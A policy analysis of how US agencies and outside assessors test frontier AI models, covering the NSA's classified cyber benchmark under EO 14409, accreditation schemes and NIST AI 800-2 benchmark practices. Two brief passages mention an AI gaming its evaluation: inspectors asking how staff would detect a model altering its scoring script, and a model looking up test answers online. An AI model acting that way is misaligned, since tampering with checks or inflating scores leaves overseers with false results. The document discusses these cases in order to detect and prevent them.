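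The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, so it gives the government no early look at the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies might well have declined to submit their models to the NSA anyway. The agency can still download such a model after its release and run the benchmark on it, since the order does not restrict the benchmark to models that developers volunteer. Some American companies that publish their weights fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

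It is also unclear whether a company in the framework may still share its models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*. If not, UK AISI could lose some of its pre-release access to American models.

### What a classified benchmark changes

Secret tasks stay out of training data, so a model can't score well by having memorized the answers. The agencies can also reuse the tasks on next year's models and compare the results fairly. This works only if the developer doesn't see the tasks. Running a test on the developer's own servers may reveal every task, so the agencies need to run the model somewhere they control.

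The drawback of a classified benchmark is that outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. Suppose one has 100 tasks and the threshold for designation is 60, but a faulty scoring script fails every answer on ten of the tasks. A model solves 65 tasks, including seven of the faulty ten, so it scores 58 and avoids the designation. If the benchmark were public, a developer would probably notice that correct answers were being failed and complain, but when it is classified, the developer may never learn its model's score, let alone which tasks the model failed.

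Scoring errors are easy to fix once somebody finds them. It is harder to tell whether the 100 tasks are a good guide to what the model could do in a real operation, and specialists are likely to disagree. NIST would normally seek public comment on such a question. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that the NSA's criteria will not go through that process, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* pointed out that most of the developers' staff have no security clearance, so secret briefings would only partly help.

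Not everything about a test has to be secret, however. NIST hides the photographs in its face recognition tests but publishes the software interface, the error formulas and the results. The NSA could likewise hide its tasks but publish how many there are, what skills they cover, how many attempts a model gets and how the agency calculates the uncertainty in a score. It could reasonably hide the threshold too, since a developer who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it. But knowing the number of attempts would probably not help an attacker.

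### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that this concentrates authority "with no outside validation", so no independent expert can catch errors. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors and NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

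Defenders can reply that CAISI also writes methods and runs tests, and that NIST has done both in face recognition for years without much complaint. But face recognition developers can read NIST's method and see their competitors' results, and NIST makes no decisions about their products. The NSA would write the test and decide what the result means, both in secret. The director must consult other officials, but they are all in the executive branch. Representative Lori Trahan made the point more broadly, telling Nolan's readers that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

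The harm from a wrong label depends on what happens to a model that receives it, and is small if the developer can simply decline to hand the model over. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label. The order also gives developers no way to appeal, because it creates no legal rights against the government. Ropes & Gray expected that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure, particularly if their competitors joined.

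The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* went further, arguing that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch in July. A company in OpenAI's position would have had good reason to think refusing was risky.

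Yet both episodes came before the benchmark was due, and they arguably strengthen the case for having one. The Commerce Department apparently acted against Anthropic after another company told it about a loophole in the models' restrictions. A test with a known time limit, even a secret one, would be a better basis for such a decision than a competitor's tip. But nothing in the order requires the government to wait for the test.

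### Whether the agencies can do the work

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubted that the three lead agencies have the capacity. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It was also proposing to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks generally. The NSA had escaped steep cuts, though it lost leaders in a political purge in 2025.

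Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's acting head insisted the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the order, but also that more than a thousand staff had left, including experts in AI security. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had already reported that CISA was playing a secondary role in the response to Mythos. In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was not part of the White House's new AI task force. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

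The criticism is therefore strong against CISA and plausible against the Treasury, but much weaker against the NSA, which has the main job. Moving the benchmark to CAISI would not solve the staffing problem, because CAISI is a small office. CISA's decline does weaken the check on the NSA, because CISA's director is one of the few people whom the NSA director must consult about a determination.

The Brennan Center also asked what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the testers and the developer disagree about how serious a flaw is. Under the order, the developer could apparently release the model anyway. Defenders might point out that testing can continue after release, but that offers little protection if the model turns out to be dangerous.

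### Dangers other than hacking

EO 14409 requires a benchmark of cyber capability only. A model that is mediocre at hacking but can help someone make a biological weapon might never reach the threshold. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that the administration's policy centred on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety, which includes, for example, whether a model follows its developers' intentions.

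Starting with hacking is defensible. Mythos had just shown that a model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software, and cyber tasks are relatively easy to score because an attack either succeeds or fails. The order also does not change CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks. If the August framework covers "national security risks" in general, it may already extend beyond hacking. The government would then need other tests to decide which models the framework covers, and the order does not require anyone to write them.

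### How CAISI and the security agencies work together

CAISI and the NSA were already working together before the order. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI still chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the National Institutes of Health and three departments:

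- Defense, whose participants included the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- Energy, which brought in ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, whose participants included CISA

By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than 10 agencies. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, as well as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members work together to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks and carry out red-teaming.

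CAISI obtains the model under its agreement with the developer, and specialists from other agencies can join the evaluation and regularly give CAISI feedback through TRAINS. A nuclear laboratory can supply questions that CAISI's staff could not write, and CAISI has experience in getting a model to perform at its best. This arrangement answers much of the argument that security agencies should lead because of their secret knowledge, without putting one in charge.

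For cyber tests, EO 14409 reverses the roles that CAISI and the NSA have in TRAINS, which CAISI chairs and the NSA contributes to. Under the order, the NSA's director makes the decisions and CAISI's parent body advises. The order mentions neither CAISI nor TRAINS, so it is unclear whether a developer with a CAISI agreement now has to deal with two sets of testers. Later in June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and discussed them alongside the order's new assignments for the security agencies (*CAISI Letter*, Budd 2026).

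In Britain, the civilian body obtains the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through UK AISI. British intelligence officers get the early access that Himes and Kosiba want for American agencies, and they can get it without deciding which models count as dangerous.

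## The case for standards bodies setting the rules while outside assessors test

Under a third arrangement, a standards body such as NIST would write the methods, a body with official authority would check which non-government laboratories and auditors are competent, and those assessors would do most of the testing. The idea has spread quickly. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* treats a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 as the most important sign of this, though Fathom is hardly neutral, having spent two years developing an arrangement of this kind. By October, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits.

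### Why separate the rules from the testing

Limited capacity is a strong reason for a government institute to leave testing to outside assessors for the many products built on AI models, but a weaker reason for the few models at the frontier. Suppose six frontier developers each release four models a year, and a thorough test takes five people four weeks. That comes to 480 person-weeks, or about 11 people working all year, which a government institute could manage. If 500 companies also build medical, legal or financial products on those models, and each product needs the same amount of testing, that adds 10,000 person-weeks, or more than 200 people.

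Supporters also expect private assessors to move faster. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) describes them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private assessors can probably hire more quickly than a government office, although the draft act would let CAISI pay its experts above the normal federal scale.

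Another argument is that a body that both writes and runs a test is grading its own work. If nobody else uses the method, nobody finds out whether the written instructions are clear. Suppose testers must give a model "adequate time" for each task, which the institute's staff all take to mean two hours. Three outside laboratories allow one, two and ten hours, and report scores of 40%, 50% and 70%. The spread shows that the instruction is too vague. Outside laboratories also have less reason to defend a bad method, since they didn't write it. Critics of the NSA's double role under EO 14409 have the same worry.

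The Federation of American Scientists points to other industries, including cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the public does not simply trust the maker. These comparisons support independent scrutiny, but only some of them support having standards bodies set the rules while outside assessors test. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and drug companies run their own trials, which a government agency then reviews. Toys and company accounts are closer matches. Accredited outside laboratories must test children's products before sale, and private firms audit listed companies, while a board under government oversight inspects the auditors.

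The Federation also has a political reason for preferring outside assessors. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have agencies oversee private assessors instead. This would give the White House less direct control over test results. But an administration that wanted a different result could still pressure whoever licenses the assessors.

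### How accreditation works

An accredited laboratory can carry out a stated test properly, but the test itself may be poor. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) has accredited laboratories since the 1970s, in fields including building materials, voting systems and encryption.

NVLAP sets up a programme for a field when a law, an agency or a private group calls for one. The process starts with a written method, which has to be precise enough for a visitor to see whether a laboratory is following it. "Run these 200 tasks, with ten attempts each and this scoring script" might be precise enough, while "Test whether the model is dangerous" would be too vague.

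The laboratory then applies for a competence check, in which it has to show that it meets ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories that covers impartiality, staff skills, equipment, records and the reporting of results. Technical experts visit, read the procedures, interview staff and watch them work. If the experts find faults, the laboratory has to correct them or explain how it will. At a laboratory that tests AI models, the experts might watch a staff member run a hacking benchmark and then ask how the staff member would notice if a model had altered the scoring script.

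Laboratories must also take proficiency tests where suitable ones exist. An organiser sends the same item to several laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. A common way to score them is:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ standard deviation set by the organiser

By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a z of 3 or more in either direction means something has gone wrong. If the organiser sends out a model with a reference score of 60% on a benchmark and sets the standard deviation at 3 percentage points, a laboratory that reports 64% has a z of 1.3 and passes. One that reports 71% has a z of 3.7 and needs to find out why. Every laboratory must test the same version of the model, which is easy with open weights but harder when the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps updating it. Even if the laboratories agree, they could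 all be measuring the same meaningless quantity.

NVLAP continues to monitor laboratories after accrediting them. It renews accreditation every year, visits during the first renewal year and every two years after that, and can make extra visits in between. This schedule suits testing concrete better than testing AI, because two years can cover several generations of models. NVLAP can also suspend or withdraw accreditation from a laboratory that no longer meets the requirements. Otherwise, a laboratory could pass its first inspection and then cut corners without losing its accreditation.

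Encryption shows how the arrangement works in practice. Accredited laboratories test cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. NIST and the Canadian government then review the laboratories' reports and issue certificates. ACT's *Technical Standards and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from a technology trade association, says chronic underfunding has impaired NIST's ability to validate these modules. ACT wants NIST to stay out of anything close to regulation, so it has a reason to stress the cost of new duties. Still, the example weakens the capacity argument for outside testing, because outside laboratories don't remove the delay if a government office has to approve every report.

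### Who pays, who chooses and who accredits

Four American proposals would use outside assessors, and they differ most in how far they separate the assessor from the company under test.

| Proposal | Who pays the assessor | Who chooses the assessor | Who accredits or approves assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verification organisations | The developer | The developer | CAISI in the June draft; a new under secretary of commerce in the July bill |
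| Federally funded research centres | The federal government | The Department of War | The Department of War |
| Independent evaluation clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, with government oversight |
| Industry self-regulatory organisation | Probably its members | Unsettled | Unsettled, possibly the organisation itself |

The draft Great American AI Act would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". DLA Piper explains that the verifier would audit the developer twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asked, and send its reports to CAISI. It could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House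 of Representatives, 2026) would also have CAISI evaluate AI systems itself, so the draft only partly separates setting the rules from testing.

A narrower bill followed on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has five original cosponsors, including Trahan. It has two levels of outside checking, which depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over three years:

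- A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion also needs a licensed verifier, which must judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months.

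The licensing rules reverse the usual order of accreditation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a would-be verifier submits its own plan, including benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary decides whether it is adequate. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but two verifiers could still test the same model in different ways and both keep their licences. This leaves room for new methods in a fast-moving field but makes results hard to compare.

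The verifier must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because the bill treats risk mitigation as "acceptable" if they do. A test can estimate how often a model completes a hacking task, but it can't determine how many deaths from a rare attack would outweigh the benefits of cheaper software. In most accreditation schemes, a legislature or regulator makes that kind of judgement, and the laboratory only reports whether the product meets the limit.

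The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. For the yearly compliance audit, the developer and auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

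The weakness in using outside assessors is that an auditor who wants repeat business has a financial reason to avoid criticizing the developer. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for another five years. A critical report that raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points would cost the auditor an expected $2.5 million, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. A familiar example from accounting is Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the company collapsed in 2001 while also selling it consulting.

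Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though it may also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending long lists of precautions. The June draft was more lenient in that it protected verifiers from liability for losses from models they had audited, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

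The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from AI companies, accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. An auditor could then report an unwelcome finding without worrying that the company would hire somebody else next year. The scheme would also provide steadier funding for new auditing firms, which could otherwise struggle to get started.

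This seems the best of the four designs for independence, but companies can choose whether to pay the fees. A company that expects a bad report can stay out, and the companies that most need an audit may be the most likely to do so. Assigning auditors also requires several who could do the job. If only two firms know how to test a frontier model for biological risks, a neutral choice between them will not achieve much.

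The Federation of American Scientists also wants the Pentagon to designate qualified research centres as assessors for the classified process under EO 14409. The Pentagon would choose from centres that the government already funds and that universities or non-profit organisations run, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision about a model.

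These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the security agencies, with which they already work closely. A centre that told the NSA its benchmark was faulty would be criticising a client. Using these centres would still be better than having no outside check, particularly for tests that people without clearances can't see. But adding an assessor would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days.

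*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it.

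An industry body would have good technical knowledge and could start without a new law. But the stockbrokers' organisation is powerful largely because most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep releasing models. The members would also write the rules for their own audits, which is close to the problem that outside assessors are meant to solve.

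### The White House Accord

The largest companies have already promised to hire outside assessors, before anyone has settled who should accredit them. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

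1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

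The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published after its AI task force, chaired by Clayton, met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

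A company will hire its auditor up to a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would normally check it against. The auditor could help write them during that month, but it would then be auditing partly its own work. And because these standards are internal, two companies could both pass even if one had set itself a much lower minimum.

The accord also has no accreditation rule. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks, and still keep its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and reports that make clear what the assessor did not examine.

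Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would be good for its business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor with a similar interest, argues that a credible audit market would protect auditors who work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. Their interests are a reason to be cautious about the details of any rule they propose, but both are right that nothing in the accord pushes a developer to choose a thorough audit over a cheap one.

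Accreditation might also shut out some of the best testers of frontier models if it required the paperwork of a large audit firm. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers use them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Research groups such as METR mostly do technical evaluation.

Accreditation wouldn't guarantee access either. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what an assessor can see, however competent the assessor is. The FRONTIER Act would provide stronger access by giving licensed verifiers a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would require them to report any important limit on their access.

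### The European Union's division of labour

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides the work one way for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another way for general-purpose models.

High-risk systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with organisations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". Metrology is the science of measurement, so this includes the European counterparts of NIST. But the article doesn't require any measurement institute to produce a benchmark or any developer to use one.

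More of the detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Where the Act requires an outside check, a notified body carries it out. This is usually a private testing or certification company that a national authority has examined and designated. It must be independent of the company whose product it assesses, but that company normally chooses and pays it, which is a weakness that a clearinghouse would remove.

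Notified bodies also have a limited role. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the company assesses its own system. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body if the company has not fully applied harmonised standards. AI inside products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through that existing process.

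For general-purpose models, the Act lets a public authority, the Commission's AI Office, evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can demand access to the model, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while CAISI has no comparable power.

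Outside assessors still have a role in testing. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers of the most capable models agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, including one for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. That exception evidently allows for a possible shortage of evaluators.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for most high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the harmonised standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament and the member states then backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

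The split makes sense when staff are limited. There are few frontier models, so a public office can examine them, while private bodies and the companies handle a much larger number of products.

### France's metrology laboratory

A measurement institute can test AI without being in charge of other testers, as France's does. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) leads the country's work on measurement and also tests and certifies products for paying customers. It has evaluated AI systems since 2008, including translation software, speech recognition and robots. In 2021 it began to certify the processes by which companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI.

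LNE is also a member of INESIA, the institute for AI evaluation and security that France created in January 2025. The other technical members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a government unit that studies digital platforms. INESIA coordinates these bodies rather than replacing them. France can therefore draw on LNE's experience as a metrology laboratory and rely on other members for expertise in cyberattacks.

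LNE does not accredit its competitors. A separate French body, COFRAC, accredits them as well as LNE's own laboratories. European law forbids all national accreditation bodies from offering the same services as the laboratories and certifiers they assess. This separation matters because LNE could win a rival's customers if it had the power to withdraw that rival's accreditation.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would both evaluate models and license the private verifiers who assess them. CAISI does not sell its tests, so it would have less to gain from shutting out a rival, but it might still judge verifiers by how closely their results matched its own. NIST already has a way to reduce this problem, because NVLAP is separate from the laboratories that do its measurement research. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar by giving the licensing to an under secretary.

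### Accrediting assessors before the methods are settled

Critics object that accreditation requires settled methods, and AI evaluation has few. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult", and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An accredited laboratory could therefore follow a poor method perfectly and still certify a dangerous model.

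Europe's delay supports this objection. The Act had legal force, a timetable and a procedure for designating notified bodies, yet the high-risk rules had to wait for written standards. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A mandatory audit can also make people think a problem has been dealt with when the auditor looked at only a small part of it.

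Defenders reply that methods improve with use. NIST issued its first standard for cryptographic modules in 1994, began validating products against it the next year, and has replaced it twice. If NIST had waited for a perfect standard, it would have learned much less about what was wrong with the first one. Private firms are already trying something similar for AI. Desai describes a joint service in which auditors combine an established type of report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

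The reply works better for encryption than for frontier models. A cryptographic module either produces the output that the standard specifies or it doesn't, so people tend to notice mistakes in the method. When testers estimate how much a model would help a terrorist, they have no known correct answer to check against. Using a method also improves it only if people compare their results and admit their failures, and the accord doesn't require auditors to share anything with each other.

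Accreditation could still start with the parts of the work that are already well understood. An accreditor can check today whether an assessor keeps model weights secure, has no financial tie to the developer, reads the records of what a model did and reports how many attempts it allowed the model. It could also send every assessor the same open-weight model once a year and publish the spread of their scores on each benchmark. It could then begin to accredit assessors for the benchmarks on which their scores agree closely, while wider spreads would show which methods need more work.

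## Whether written guidance makes benchmark results valid and comparable

CAISI, the NSA and outside assessors all need a written method for testing AI models. The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is voluntary and covers benchmarks that a computer runs and scores.

### How NIST wrote AI 800-2

CAISI released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on research on measurement and CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American companies. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, buy or assess AI systems. CAISI asked commenters which practices were established and which were emerging, so it evidently did not think the field had agreed on all of them.

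NIST does not appear to have published a revised or final version. Its list of CAISI news showed none in early December. It has meanwhile issued drafts on related subjects, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Other governments have used the draft anyway. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that builds on the draft. It follows much the same steps and gives third-party assessors specific advice on several of them.

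### One chemistry test, step by step

In this hypothetical example, two competent and honest testers, Alice and Bob, want to know whether a model can answer graduate-level chemistry questions. The scores below are invented, but each shows a real way careful testers can disagree.

Under the draft's Practice 1.1, a tester begins by defining the objective. NAAIMES advises testers to decide why they are testing, define the ability precisely and state what they are leaving out. "Can answer chemistry questions" could mean what the model knows unaided, or what a chemist could get from it when it has a search engine and a calculator. Suppose Alice tests a model without tools and gets 62%, and Bob tests the same model with tools and gets 74%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the figures might think Bob had tested a better model.

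Practice 1.2 covers the choice of benchmark. Suppose the model gets 90% of factual questions right and 40% of questions that require planning a long synthesis. Alice's benchmark is 70% factual questions and 30% planning questions, so the model scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75%. Bob's has the reverse mix, so the same model scores 55%. Alice and Bob would see the difference if they read a sample of the questions, as NAAIMES recommends, but that wouldn't show them which mix represents graduate chemistry.

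They also need a benchmark of suitable difficulty. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, includes chemistry, but the best models now get more than 90% of it right, which leaves little room to tell them apart. A newer benchmark may be hard enough but measure something else. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI made to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. DualChem might suit a security agency better than a university that wants a tutor.

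Practice 2.1 covers the protocol, the full set of procedures for a run. The draft has four design principles: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, control of costs, and performance optimisation, which means finding the conditions under which a model performs best. These principles can conflict. Suppose Alice tests two models on chemistry with the same prompt, and the first scores 70% and the second 64%. Bob adjusts the prompt to suit each model and gets 72% and 76%. They now disagree about which model is better at chemistry. NAAIMES says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the tester wants to learn.

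Testers who adjust prompts need to do so on questions that don't count towards the final score. Otherwise, the prompt may suit those particular questions and the score will be too high. NAAIMES calls using the same questions for both one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in getting a model to perform well. As a starting point, it suggests keeping two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 questions, Bob might have only 22 left for the final test, so each one would be worth 4.5 percentage points. NAAIMES concedes that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, and with a small benchmark Bob might do better to tune on another set.

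Many smaller settings also affect the score. A model can spend more or less effort reasoning before it answers. The company that hosts it may store its internal numbers at lower precision to save money, which can make it less capable even though its name stays the same. Chemistry questions can also trigger the model's safeguards. Suppose it refuses eight of 100 questions because they mention toxic compounds, and answers 69 of the others correctly. The score is 69% if Alice counts refusals as wrong, but 69/92, or 75%, if Bob leaves them out.

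Multiple-choice answers are simple to score, but a script that searches written answers for "isopropanol" will reject "propan-2-ol", which is the same compound. Testers therefore often use another language model as the judge, although recognising that two answers mean the same thing is one of the abilities they are trying to test. NAAIMES recommends checking the judge against human graders on a representative sample of answers.

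Even when two testers grade answers identically, their scores can differ greatly if they use different rules to combine repeated attempts. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask a model the same 100 questions five times, and both find that it gets 50 questions right every time, 20 right three times, 20 right once and 10 never. Alice reports a score of 90% because she counts a question as correct if any of the five answers is right, while Bob reports 50% because he requires all five to be right.

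| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on at least one attempt | 90% |
| Right on most attempts | 70% |
| Average over all attempts | 66% |
| Right on every attempt | 50% |

All four scores come from the same 500 answers. The 90% score is relevant to someone worried about an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer. The 50% score is a better guide for a laboratory that plans to use the model without checking its work.

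The draft's later practices on running an evaluation cover tracking results and debugging. NAAIMES recommends starting with small runs, keeping complete logs and reading transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results. If an evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that the model looked up six of the answers online, she can turn off internet access and run the test again. Had she looked only at the total, she would have reported a score that was too high.

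NAAIMES also advises testers to check that their early results are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's own, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a badly configured model. But a tester who looks for mistakes only when the result differs from the developer's will tend to miss errors that bring the two closer together, so independent results would drift towards the scores they were supposed to check. Testers can avoid this by reading a random sample of transcripts whatever the score.

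The last part of the draft concerns analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1 covers uncertainty, which comes partly from the model's randomness and partly from the choice of questions. NIST AI 800-3 treats uncertainty in more detail. Under Practice 3.2, testers share their methods and consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. The draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 covers qualifying claims, so Alice should write "66% on these 100 questions, averaged over five attempts without tools" instead of "the model has mastered graduate chemistry".

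Publishing results for each question and attempt improves comparability the most. With Bob's data, Alice can apply her own rule for combining attempts, count refusals her way and see whether they still disagree. She can also see that Bob used a different reasoning effort setting, though she can't work out what the model would have scored with more effort.

So two testers can follow such guidance carefully and still get different scores, although readers should be able to find out why. A test method that NVLAP could accredit laboratories against would have to specify many more of these choices. NIST could more easily write such a method for one purpose, like measuring basic hacking skills, than for language models in general.

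### What commenters found missing

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents argue that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy. Their example is an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. That average could mean that it always fails on the same 30 tasks out of 100, in which case a company can give those tasks to people, or that it fails on a different 30 each time, in which case the company can't rely on it for anything.

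The researchers divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with rewording, changes in data formats and technical faults.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is whether it respects set limits, and how much harm it does when it doesn't.

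Researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when instructions were reworded. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks and no models from 2026. Still, the results make it hard to treat a rising accuracy score as evidence that a model is becoming dependable.

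They wanted NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle and to routinely require several runs. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Running every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and rewording each task in several ways multiplies the cost again. This seems worthwhile for an agent that will issue refunds without supervision, but less so for a quick comparison of ten chatbots.

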